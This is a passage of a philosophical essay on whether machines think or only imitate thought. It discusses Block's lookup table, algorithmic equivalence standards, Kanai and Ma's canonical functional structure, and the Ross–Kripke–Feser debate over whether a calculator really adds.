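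A table that handles conversation would need far more entries. Suppose someone types 50 remarks of 20 words each from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible first remarks, so a table that covered only the first remark would need roughly one entry for every atom in the observable universe. For all 50 remarks, there are (10^80)^50, or 10^4000, possible sequences.

Most of these histories are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves a vast number. Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then gives 10^1500 possible strings. The tree version stores a single reply to each remark, so it would need to branch only on the other person's 50 sentences, which reduces the number of complete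 conversations to 10^750.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the lookup table as a trade-off in which enough memory reduces computation to a minimum. People clearly don't talk by looking up stored replies, because a human brain, with around 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, can't store even a tiny fraction of the replies it can give.

### Whether an impossible machine proves anything

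In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks that arguments like Block's rely on misdirection. He imagines a person in a room who can't add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book gives the sum for every possible list. It would need 10^200 entries, so even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, which is Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. A second book, closer to a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for combining them. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

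Levesque uses these books to challenge Searle's example of a man who memorises the Chinese rulebook. Whether the man would learn Chinese depends on what is in the book. Levesque suspects that any book small enough to exist, and good enough to produce the conversation, would teach him the language. For addition, he says, the claim that one could "in principle" get the sums without adding is empty, because it depends on a book that nobody could have.

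Aaronson's earlier essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a related reply to Searle. A compact program that conversed like a person could not have stored its answers. To explain its answers, we would have to suppose that it contained representations of abstract concepts, an ability to learn and reason, and much else that we expect to find in a mind. On this view, the rate at which the resources a machine needs grow with the length of a conversation matters a great deal. A lookup table's size multiplies with every added remark, while an efficient program's requirements grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length. Aaronson finds it extremely interesting that this difference might separate thinkers from non-thinkers, but he declines to say whether it does.

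If a program is small, we can infer fairly safely that it works out its answers instead of looking them up. The post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this inference into a test. A lookup table must contain at least one entry for every input that people have tried, so a program too short to hold all those entries is not a lookup table. The inference from working out answers to understanding them is weaker. A program that adds numbers column by column is small because sums follow a simple pattern, and it uses that pattern whether or not it understands what a number is.

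Daniel Dennett put a version of the complexity reply to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that anyone who adopts this definition has already accepted psychologism, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the thinker. He also thought the definition was ambiguous. If a thinker must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail, since our methods may only delay it for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some cleverly shortened version of his machine might pass.

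Block's main answer, though, is that the machine's size doesn't matter. The claim that intelligence is simply the capacity for sensible replies is about what the word means or what intelligence is, so it must hold in every logically possible case, including those that physics rules out. Block also suggests that physics may not rule out the machine, since the whole list could fit inside something the size of a human head if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. Even if no such matter exists, people in a world with different physics could have the same psychology as us.

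If the table really is unintelligent, Block is right about the definition, because one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it, however large the table has to be. Levesque is also right that the example gives nobody a reason to suspect that any actual speaker, or any simulation someone could build, is a table. A sceptic can use Block's machine to show that the right answers don't guarantee thought, but still has to show separately that a simulated mathematician gets her answers in a way that doesn't count as thinking.

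### Working through the process

Suppose the simulated mathematician is given a diagram of a knot that no one has drawn before. The program has no stored answer for it. It updates the states that stand for her neurons step by step, and its output depends on those steps, including which lemma it retrieved and which false start it abandoned. One could build an Aunt Bertha table by running a simulation of her through every possible hour and storing its replies, but the table would then hold only replies that the simulation had already computed.

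Block anticipated simulations of this kind and doubted that they think either. He imagines a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in a philosopher's body and uses the results to control a robot. The robot behaves just as the philosopher would, but Block thinks the machine is calculating paths to mimic someone doing philosophy, rather than doing philosophy itself. He says much the same of computers that simulate the philosopher's neurons or her psychological mechanisms. Dennett's condition may not exclude any of these simulations, because simulating another hour of behaviour may only require solving the same equations again, without a combinatorial explosion.

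Block dismissed the table as unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He can't dismiss a simulation of every neuron in a brain for the same reason, because its processing isn't elementary. He instead offers a variant of Searle's room. A small person who speaks only Chinese sits in the robot's head and uses a manual describing the philosopher's psychology to work out which noises she would make in reply to a question in English. As with Searle's man, this person's ignorance of English doesn't show that the whole system is ignorant of it.

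Block calls this part of his case incomplete. In a note, he warns that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate, and he claims that some systems run by people shuffling symbols would be intelligent. He says we are justified in denying that the robot is intelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. By that criterion, a simulation could be intelligent if the causal relations among its states did mirror ours. That depends on whether a running computer has those relations or only contains a description of them, and we can't tell which from its answers.

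A faithful simulation therefore reproduces more than outward behaviour. Block's table matches only Aunt Bertha's replies, while a simulation of her also goes through a process that corresponds to the way she reaches them. Losing one memory would affect every answer that depends on it, as with the mathematician's forgotten lemma. A sceptic may still argue that the simulation only describes her thinking, but that objection concerns what goes on inside the machine, and Block's table does not support it.

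## When two systems have the same capacity

A teacher asks two pupils for 47 × 36, and both write 1,692. Ruth uses long multiplication, adding 6 × 47 = 282 and 30 × 47 = 1,410. Omar repeatedly halves 36, ignoring remainders, and writes 36, 18, 9, 4, 2, 1 in one column. In the next column he repeatedly doubles 47 and writes 47, 94, 188, 376, 752, 1,504. He then adds the numbers in the second column that stand beside an odd number, which are 188 (beside 9) and 1,504 (beside 1).

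Most people would say both pupils can multiply. Whether they have the same capacity depends on how much has to match, as it does for a mathematician and a simulation of her.

### From equal answers to equal physics

The weakest standard requires only that the two systems gave the same outputs for the inputs they actually received. A pupil who copied 1,692 from Ruth's page meets it. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. It seems to return whatever number it receives, but for the input 6 it returns 126. It was computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five inputs.

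A stronger standard requires two systems to give the same output for every possible input, which cognitive scientists call weak equivalence. Ruth and Omar meet it if neither ever makes a mistake. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms can produce the same outputs. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same outputs, so people test a sample of inputs.

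Two systems can respond alike on a sample of inputs and differently on others. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for the particular tasks, and the paper calls it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. But the paper also reports that small changes in wording can alter a task for people and not for Centaur. Their responses then differ, so Centaur falls short even of weak equivalence in the full sense.

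Ruth and Omar use different algorithms, so they are not strongly equivalent. Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs, their intermediate states correspond one to one, and whenever one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between the corresponding states. Ruth's 282 and 1,410 have no corresponding states in Omar's columns. By this definition, replacing the final "+ n" in the computer's formula with "+ (2n − n)" makes a different procedure, although the outputs stay the same.

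The neuroscientist David Marr similarly distinguished the function a system computes from the algorithm it uses to compute it. Richardson and colleagues describe weak equivalence as agreement at Marr's "computational" level and strong equivalence as agreement at his "algorithmic" level.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who made strong equivalence a central idea in psychology, also required the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Ruth recalls that 6 × 7 is 42. A younger child who adds up seven sixes may write the same rows as Ruth, but he has to work out what she remembers. Computers differ from Ruth even more than the child does. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn points out that they do arithmetic on binary numbers, using operations such as shifting the digits. Since shifting a binary number by one place doubles or halves it, a computer may well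 multiply more like Omar than like Ruth.

Two people can also follow the same algorithm with different internal causal structures. Ruth keeps the digit she is carrying in her head, where each new carry replaces the last. Lena uses the same method but writes each carry in its own box on the page. If the 4 that Ruth carried from 6 × 7 sticks in her mind, she may carry 4 again instead of the 2 from 3 × 7, which makes her second row 1,610 and her answer 1,892. Lena's carries can't get stuck in this way because she doesn't keep them all in one place.

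Sharing a causal structure means matching part by part, as with the mathematician and her copy. *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* quotes a definition of implementation that pairs each component of a physical system's state with a component of the computation's state.

The strictest standard also requires the two systems to have the same physical constitution. We don't require this for multiplication, which people can do with chalk or a pencil. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that Kanai's theory of consciousness still rests on an abstraction, because two systems could share the causal organisation it requires but differ in physical constitution. Every standard short of physical sameness abstracts in this way, which is a problem only if the capacity depends on what the system is made of.

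### What timing and mistakes reveal

Someone could tell Ruth from Omar by timing them, without seeing their work. For 47 × 32, Omar's halves are 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Only the last is odd, so he reads off 1,504 with nothing to add. For 47 × 31, his halves are 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, all odd, so he has to add five numbers to reach 1,457. Ruth will find the two problems about equally hard, or the second slightly easier.

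Pylyshyn builds a test on differences like this in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. Two procedures are "complexity equivalent" if the resources they use, such as steps, time or memory, vary in the same way with the input. Total time doesn't matter, because one system may just be faster. He treats complexity equivalence as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

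Psychologists have used timing in this way. Buller describes an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, and two seconds later had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the length of the list but didn't depend on where the digit was in the list. They seemed to keep searching to the end of the list even after finding the digit. A program that stopped as soon as it found the digit would give the same answers by a different algorithm.

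A program can't pass this test by printing a plausible reaction time beside each answer. Pylyshyn treats the time as evidence of the steps that produced the answer, so a time that the program merely calculates isn't evidence of those steps.

An algorithm on paper has a number of steps but no duration. To treat people's reaction times as evidence of which algorithm they use, a psychologist has to assume that ranking tasks by number of steps is comparable to ranking them by reaction time. Buller argues that this assumption is justified only if each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state. Functionalists may dislike that conclusion, since they think the same mental state can occur in very different materials, but they could accept the correspondence for human brains without accepting it for every possible mind.

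Mistakes can also reveal which method someone is using. If Ruth misremembers 6 × 7 as 44, she gets 1,694, while Omar never uses that fact. If Omar doubles 188 and gets 366, his error of 10 doubles twice and he ends up with 1,652. Pylyshyn describes BUGGY, a model built entirely from children's subtraction errors, in which what look like random slips come from a large number of detailed rules.

Buller objects that mistakes are outputs too. If two theories match everything a person would answer, right or wrong, her mistakes can't help us choose between them. This is correct, but it shows that "the same answers" is ambiguous. Ruth and Omar are weakly equivalent if we count only the answers their methods give, but probably not if we also count their slips.

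### Merging states that have the same future

*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines a state by everything it could lead to, so that systems can be compared without first deciding what their internal states mean. For example, a lift might be at floor 3 with its doors open and a call waiting from floor 7. Pressing the close button may shut the doors, and the lift may then go up. The controller might store this situation in either of two memory registers. If no sequence of button presses could ever make the lift behave differently depending on which register is used, Kanai and Ma count the two arrangements as one state.

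In symbols, let out(x, w) be the output a system S gives if it starts in state x and then receives the sequence of inputs w. Two states are equivalent when no sequence can tell them apart:

x ∼ y if and only if out(x, w) = out(y, w) for every w

Let R be the set of states that S can reach from its starting state. The "canonical functional structure" of S, written Can(S), is what remains of R after all equivalent states have merged:

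Can(S) = R / ∼

Can(S) also keeps the transitions, so it is a smaller machine and not just a list of groups.

Their own example is a machine with four states, a, b, c and d, which receives 0s and 1s. It outputs "even" in states a and b and "odd" in states c and d. A 1 moves it between a and c, or between b and d. A 0 moves it between a and b, or between c and d. If it starts in a, its output shows whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. Its state also depends on whether the number of 0s is even, but this never affects its output. Can(S) therefore merges a with b and c with d, leaving two states.

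Kanai and Ma prove that any two deterministic systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same Can(S), apart from the names of the states. After any history of inputs, a system's complete behaviour determines how it would respond to every continuation. The merged states are these patterns of response, so Can(S) doesn't depend on any further facts about the system's inner workings.

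Can(S) is therefore another way of describing a system's complete input-output behaviour. It is the same for Ruth and Omar if the only output is a correct product. It is also the same for a thinker and a version of Block's table that covers every possible history. In their later paper, Kanai and Ma accept this result and conclude that Can(S) probably leaves out structure that matters to consciousness.

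### Reaching inside the machine

Their remedy is to count what happens when someone interferes with a system's parts or inspects them. An intervention a sets a part to some value or holds it there. A readout J gives the values of one or more parts together. Let trace(x, a, w, J) be the sequence of values that J shows when the system starts in x, undergoes a and receives w. Then:

x ∼ₘ y if and only if trace(x, a, w, J) = trace(y, a, w, J) for every a, w and J

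MCan(S) = R / ∼ₘ

MCan(S), the "mechanism-enriched" structure, also keeps the effects of the interventions and readouts. If a readout of the four-state machine shows its full internal state, a and b no longer merge, because an inspector could see whether the number of 0s was even.

Kanai and Ma illustrate the difference with a toy machine that has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. It receives an input u at each step, and its output is whatever x holds. The rule is:

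x' = y and y' = x XOR u

The primes mark the next values, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. After the first input, x takes y's old value, 0, and y becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1. After the second, x becomes 1 and y becomes 0 XOR 0 = 0. The table shows the whole run and a second run in which someone holds y at 1 from the second step on.

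| Step | Input received | x and y | Output | x and y, with y held | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The outputs change from 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Merging has no effect on this machine because its present output shows x and its next output shows y, so all four states can be distinguished from outside.

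An engineer could build the same computation as a one-way circuit, with components x0, y0, x1, y1 and so on up to x4 and y4. Each component computes its value once, from the components before it. For any input short enough for the circuit, its outputs match the original machine's. But no single component does the job of y. If someone sets y2 to 1, x3 becomes 1, but y3 is still x2 XOR the third input, which is 1 XOR 1 = 0. The outputs are then 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. To get 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, someone has to set y3 to 1 as well.

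Kanai and Ma conclude that no one-to-one pairing of interventions preserves their effects, so the two systems differ in MCan(S) even though no input-output test distinguishes them. The circuit resembles Lena, who has a separate box for every carry.

A critic could reply that holding y at 1 for several steps counts as several acts. Setting y to 1 only at step 2, then releasing it, gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in the original machine, as it does in the circuit. The difference therefore depends on treating a memory cell as one part that lasts through time. That seems reasonable for a physical cell that the machine keeps reading and rewriting. Kanai and Ma leave open whether lasting parts matter to experience.

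A stored list of the machine's outputs fails more clearly, because nothing in it plays the role of y. Ma and Kanai make a similar comparison with a Hopfield network, a small network of connected nodes that settles into one of several stored patterns. If someone disturbs a node, the network either corrects the disturbance or switches to a different pattern, but a table of its answers has no process that could do either.

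### Range, limits and understanding

Any comparison of capacities also has to cover a range of situations. Pylyshyn imagines a box that transmits English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. Because of the spelling rule "i before e except after c", a double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer signal, when the order reverses. Somebody could build a model that reproduced this pattern for years and still know almost nothing about the box. If the box transmitted German, the pattern would disappear, even though the wiring was the same.

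Limits of memory and attention raise a different problem. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence (her knowledge of a language) from her performance (how she uses it on a particular occasion, when she may be tired or lose track of a long sentence). Pylyshyn's *Rules and Representations* (1988) credits Chomsky with bringing scientific realism back to psychology. For a realist, competence is a fact about the speaker, not just a tidied-up summary of what she says.

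Ruth's method works for numbers of any length, although she might fail at three digits when working in her head. A copy of her performance would have to fail where she does, while a copy of her competence could do better. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, but it has a fixed range. Pylyshyn notes that it drops digits when an answer is too long for its display, and that rounding can make the last digit wrong by one.

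Logical potential is closer to competence, since it includes what the mathematician could work out on a better day or with another week. But it can't ignore every limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a Turing machine as an idealised device with unlimited time and storage. Anyone who can follow simple written instructions could carry out any algorithm they were given if they, too, had unlimited time and storage and never got bored. Ruth and the mathematician would then have much the same capacity, which is absurd. A useful comparison has to give both systems similar and fairly modest help.

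Some people would add that a capacity only counts if its owner exercises it with understanding. One pupil may multiply 47 by 36 correctly without knowing why the second row ends in 0. Another knows that the 3 in 36 stands for thirty, expects an answer a little below 50 × 36 = 1,800, and checks it by subtracting 3 × 36 = 108. Much of what people mean by "understanding" here consists of further abilities like these, which a wider range of questions would test. Searle means something more, which he thinks a machine could lack even if it had all these abilities and the same formal organisation as the second pupil.

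### How fine the comparison should be

A standard for when two systems have the same capacity must be fine enough that a stored table of answers doesn't count as a thinker, but coarse enough that two people can share a capacity even though no two brains are identical.

Strict tests of whether two systems use the same algorithm draw overly fine distinctions even without comparing neurons. Pylyshyn points out that his complexity test counts two searches as different algorithms if they differ only in the order in which they go through a list, though many theorists would call them the same. A similarly strict test would count a pupil who multiplies by 30 first and then by 6 as using a different algorithm from Ruth.

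Pylyshyn also takes up a warning from the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon about describing steps in too little or too much detail. Treating "find the product" as a single step leaves out everything worth explaining. A record of every pencil stroke would include the 0 at the end of 1,410 but not the reason Ruth wrote it, which is that she is multiplying by 30. Pylyshyn wants basic steps that contain no further thinking, but he concedes that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for a step to be basic.

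Computer scientists have had the same difficulty with programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) gives examples that people could reasonably regard as the same algorithm even though their computations don't match step by step. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) attributes to Milner the hypothesis that a single relation between programs captures what it means for them to express the same algorithm. The paper starts instead from a weaker hypothesis, that a family of relations captures this to different degrees.

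Richardson and colleagues try to find a middle standard. They think Pylyshyn's standard, which they rename "hard equivalence", is too demanding for comparisons between brains and computers. Their own version of strong equivalence depends on how far two systems share seven features of process, including repeated attempts and revisions, tolerance of uncertainty, and responsiveness to the material they are working on. People can look for these features in very different systems, but the features describe a way of working more than a particular ability. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site, though the bees can't multiply. The standard would therefore need to require matching results as well.

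People can choose a standard for "the same capacity" to multiply that suits their purpose. A shopkeeper who wants correct bills needs only the right answers, while a teacher who wants to correct mistakes needs to know the method, and both standards can be right. Experience is harder to treat this way, because whether a simulated person is in pain shouldn't depend on what somebody else wants to know about her.

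Kanai and Ma therefore need the system itself to determine the right scale of description, but they admit that their criteria may allow several scales in one system. Ma and Kanai discuss rules for choosing among them, such as taking the scale at which interventions on the present state give the most information about the next state. They acknowledge that different rules can select different scales in the same system, and that the choice of rule depends partly on what one takes consciousness to be.

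For approximate matches, Kanai and Ma assume that a small difference in organisation makes only a small difference to experience. On this assumption, if the distance between two organisations is less than ε, the difference in experience is less than L × ε, where L is some fixed number. But nobody knows the value of L or how to measure either distance in a brain. Kanai and Ma's formal definitions also cover only deterministic systems that move in separate steps between a finite number of states, and the two have no general method for finding the relevant structure in an arbitrary physical system.

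They reply that their main conclusion survives because it covers only what follows once someone has fixed the scale. That is true, but it means we can't yet use the conclusion to show that any particular simulation has the experiences of its original.

The problem of scale is less serious for powers of thought. Any standard by which two mathematicians share the ability to prove theorems about primes must ignore large differences between their brains, and probably between their methods. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of one of them would follow her methods more closely than her colleague does, so it would be odd to credit the colleague with the ability but deny it to the simulation because its method was too different. A sceptic would do better to point to something that both mathematicians have and the simulation lacks, such as living neurons.

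## Whether a machine reasons or only imitates reasoning

The philosopher James Ross thought he had found something that mathematicians have and machines lack, and it wasn't living neurons. When a mathematician adds two numbers, it is a definite fact that she is adding, and not doing something else that happens to give the same answer. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that nothing physical could make this so. In outline:

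1. Some thinking has a determinate form. It really is addition, say, or a valid inference.
2. No physical process has a determinate form in this sense.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Since machines are wholly physical, it also follows that no machine does this kind of thinking. Ross says a machine "adds the way puppets walk". He doesn't expect its answers to be worse than ours, and thinks they may be more reliable. Arguments based on Gödel's theorems differ because they depend on finding a truth that mathematicians can see but a given machine can't prove.

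The philosopher Edward Feser, who defends Ross's argument, calls something determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has (*Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, 2017). This sense of the word is unrelated to determinism. Ross's own examples are about form. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, without mistakes, would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the correct sum for every other pair of numbers, including those too long to read out in a lifetime. Someone who uses modus ponens infers "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Her inference is valid only if its form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are.

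Ryle explained abilities by what a person would do in other situations. Ross reverses the explanation. On his view, the form of what a mathematician is doing now explains the answers she would give in other situations. A list of inputs and outputs, which he calls "the logical tail of the comet", only follows from that form.

### Plus and quus

For his second premise, Ross borrowed an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which matches plus for small numbers:

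x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The function "quus" gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5, whereas 68 + 57 is 125. Suppose that a calculator has so far received only numbers below 57. Its answers are all correct whether it has been adding or "quadding". If someone then enters 68 + 57 and the display shows 125, that rules out quus, but not a similar function that differs from plus at some larger number nobody has tried.

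Ross uses a function that differs from addition only after the machine's lifetime. His formula is compressed, but he seems to intend a function that gives x + y until 10^40 years have passed and x + y + 1 after that. By this rule, 68 and 57 make 125 today and will make 126 after 10^40 years, while addition always gives 125. The universe is only about 10^10 years old, so every answer a calculator displays in its lifetime will fit both functions. Ross adds that even an infinite run of outputs might not settle which function the machine computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones.

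Kripke's imagined sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the calculator computes. Ross thinks the conclusion should be stronger, that "the machine never adds". Adding excludes doing anything incompatible with adding, so if nothing about the machine excludes the alternatives, it isn't doing any of them. Addition also can't just be the process in the calculator's circuits, because then an old adding machine with gears couldn't do it.

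### Looking inside the machine

*More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013) objects that Ross ignores how the calculator is built. Its construction matters because a machine that quadded would need some part that responded differently to numbers of 57 and above, and an engineer could check for one. A machine that adds in columns is even easier to check. In each column it combines two digits and sometimes a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and an engineer could test them all in a moment.

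That leaves open what the machine would do with ever more columns, or in 10^40 years. Ross wrote that a physical process remains "formally vague" however minutely we describe its inner mechanisms. *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) supports this with a device that has almost nothing inside it, a conductor that receives some number of voltage pulses at one end and delivers the same number at the other. The computer scientist Edward Stabler described it in 1987 to answer Kripke, and said that it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

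But suppose the conductor can't carry more than ten pulses and outputs nothing if it receives more. Someone could then say that it computes "quidentity", which returns the same number up to ten and 0 for anything larger. The conductor can be described as either a very limited identity device or a perfect quidentity device. Ramos-Díaz imagines it travelling undamaged to another planet, where people regard quidentity as the normal rule and think the device works beautifully.

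Stabler appealed to the device's dispositions, arguing that physical laws guarantee that it would return any number of pulses if it kept working normally for long enough. Kripke had already objected to such accounts on the grounds that dispositions are finite and include errors. Real conductors burn out, and a person given a long enough number would die before finishing reading it. If a pupil regularly forgets to carry, her answers fit some other function perfectly, and nothing in her dispositions marks them as mistakes in addition. Stabler's word "normally" is supposed to exclude such cases. But Ramos-Díaz, following Kripke and the philosopher Jeff Buechner, replies that we can't say what is normal for the conductor until we know which function it is supposed to compute.

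This charge of circularity is only partly fair. Suppose a second device behaves just like the conductor, but does so by storing and counting the pulses it receives, then passing them on only if there are ten or fewer. If an engineer thickened the wire in both and sent in eleven pulses, the conductor might deliver all eleven, but the second device would still deliver none. We can discover this physical difference without deciding what either device is for, and it is a decent reason to say that only the second computes quidentity.

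Being able to predict what a device will do doesn't tell us when it has gone wrong. A fuse is a strip of metal that is supposed to melt when the current is too high, but an identical strip used as ordinary wiring has failed if it melts. A physicist can predict when each strip will melt, but needs to know more than that to say whether the melting is a fault.

### Whether thoughts are any more determinate

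Kripke's sceptic asks the same questions about people. Suppose a woman insists that she has always meant plus by "plus". All her past sums may fit some version of quus equally well. She may remember thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what she meant by those words. So the example that Ross uses to support his second premise also casts doubt on his first.

Ross replies that giving up the first premise has consequences too serious to accept, which Feser (2013) sets out in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. If nobody really adds or reasons by modus ponens, we would lose mathematics and logic, along with the sciences that depend on them. No argument would ever be valid, including any argument that nobody reasons validly. Denying that anyone adds would also require a determinate thought, because a person has to know what adding is to deny that anyone does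 it.

This defence shows that we need the distinction between adding and quadding, but not what makes it true that somebody is adding. A materialist can agree that people really add and conclude that some physical processes must be determinate. She then rejects the second premise, and the problems Feser raises don't apply to her.

Feser therefore needs to explain why the sceptic's argument applies to brain states but not to thoughts. He relies on an old scholastic distinction between two sorts of sign. A written word, a mental image and a pattern of neural activity all have a nature apart from what they mean, so they could have meant something else. A concept, he says, has no nature apart from its meaning, so the sceptic can't reinterpret it. Kripke had considered the idea that meaning plus is a basic state of this kind. He called it "desperate", because it would have to be a finite state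 in a finite mind that nobody could reinterpret as meaning quus. Feser answers that Kripke simply assumes that meaning must reduce to something else, and that a mysterious account of meaning is better than an incoherent one.

That may be a fair answer to Kripke, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. If a mental state can mean plus as a basic fact, why can't a brain state? Feser would say that a brain state also has physical properties, but that doesn't show that it could have had a different meaning, or none.

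The philosopher Peter Dillard criticised Ross's argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and replied to Feser in *Ross revisited* (2014). According to Feser, Dillard objects that Ross shows only that we can't tell from the physical facts what someone means, not that those facts don't determine it. Dillard compares mitosis, in which a dividing cell copies its chromosomes, with "schmitosis", which is exactly like mitosis for some enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Everything cells have done so far fits both descriptions, but nobody concludes from this that cell division isn't physical.

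Feser answers that the comparison fails because mitosis has no meaning to be determinate or indeterminate. That reply fits his own definition of "indeterminate" better than it fits Ross's paper. Ross applied his reasoning to every physical process, and said that a falling object satisfies some rival function just as well as it satisfies the law of free fall. If a stone can really fall despite this, we need to know why a machine can't really add. The best answer is probably that adding, unlike falling, can be done incorrectly.

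Dillard also suggests that a materialist could give up the first premise and rely on other people's reactions, so that a person counts as adding if her use of "plus" doesn't strike others as bizarre. Feser gives good counterexamples. Beginning students find it very odd to argue that either two and two make five or the sky is blue, that two and two don't make five, and that the sky must therefore be blue, but the argument is valid. Many people will nod at the invalid argument that it must be raining because rain always wets the streets and the streets are wet. A community could use better tests than puzzled looks, but Feser adds that the second argument would stay invalid even if all logicians came to accept it.

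### Whether a calculator adds

Feser's view of calculators is milder than Ross's. He says that a pocket calculator really adds, but that this depends on the intentions of its designers and users as well as its physical properties. In an exchange with the physicist Robert Oerter, he attributed this view to Ross. Oerter (2013) points out in *What Does Ross Say?* that Ross says the machine doesn't add at all, and Ross's text confirms this.

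Feser's version is easier to believe because it lets us keep talking about calculators as we always have. It also explains the fuse, whose success or failure depends on what somebody installed it to do. But Ramos-Díaz reports that Kripke imagined a device that suddenly appears in front of two designers, neither of whom made it. If one designer thinks it computes identity and the other thinks it computes quidentity, nothing physical about the device makes either of them right.

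A further question is what makes it true that a designer meant plus. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* argues that if Kripke's sceptic is right about meaning, no designer's intention can fix what a machine computes. Ramos-Díaz considers the view that intentions are physical too, in which case they would need an interpreter of their own, and so on without end. He stops the regress by concluding that the human mind isn't wholly physical. A materialist could also stop the regress at human intentions if she had a good account of them. A reader of Oerter's blog made the related point that physicalists generally accept that people have intentions, so they can agree that calculators depend on ours.

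The appeal to designers gives an odd result for a simulated mathematician. The people who wrote the program may have meant it to calculate how neurons fire, without knowing which firings correspond to adding 68 and 57. Their intentions could make it true that the computer is calculating voltages, but hardly that the simulated woman is adding. On this view, a pocket calculator adds because its designers meant it to, but she does not, at least until somebody reads her proofs.

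Oerter's best-known objection is that every reason Ross gives for denying that a computer adds applies equally to Hilda, a woman who can add. Feser (2013), in *Can machines beg the question?*, replies that the reasons apply to Hilda only if she is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. He argues that she is not purely physical, because she does formal thinking, which is determinate, and no physical process is determinate.

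The argument is valid, but a materialist can start from the premise that Hilda adds and is purely physical, and conclude that some physical process is determinate. The question is then whether Ross's second premise is more certain than the claim that Hilda is purely physical. Evidence from brain scans and injuries alone won't settle this, because Feser accepts that thinking normally requires a working brain and denies only that a working brain is enough.

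Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993) goes much further than Oerter. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. His main rule is that we shouldn't exclude Cal by any standard that would also exclude people, or that would make it impossible to tell whether other people think. He believes this defeats the objection that Cal isn't conscious, since nobody can check directly that other people are conscious. He says much the same about free will.

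Dretske, who denied that machines literally add, had a better objection. He thought a computer's symbols lack the causal links to the world that give our words their meaning. Hauser replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could write meaningfully about things she couldn't see or hear. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives them. If the numeral "2" gets its meaning from being used to count pairs of things, Hauser's pocket calculator, Cal, can at least count key presses.

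Hauser also argues that a thing can calculate even if calculating is all it does. He imagines his laptop, Sparky, running the same procedure as Cal. It would be strange to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things.

Hauser doesn't discuss quus, but his rule that we judge people and machines by the same test works well against Ross. Under that rule, the sceptic's doubts exclude both, unless we already have some reason to exempt thoughts. Hauser's first premise, that calculating is thinking, is less secure. It may seem obvious because people who calculate usually know what numbers are and notice when an answer is absurd. Ross says that following an algorithm is not the same as adding, and that the adding he means is "a form of understanding", so much of his disagreement with Hauser is about what "adding" covers. Hauser claims only that Cal has at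 least one kind of mental state, not that Cal is conscious or has a self.

### Duplicates, simulations and mistakes

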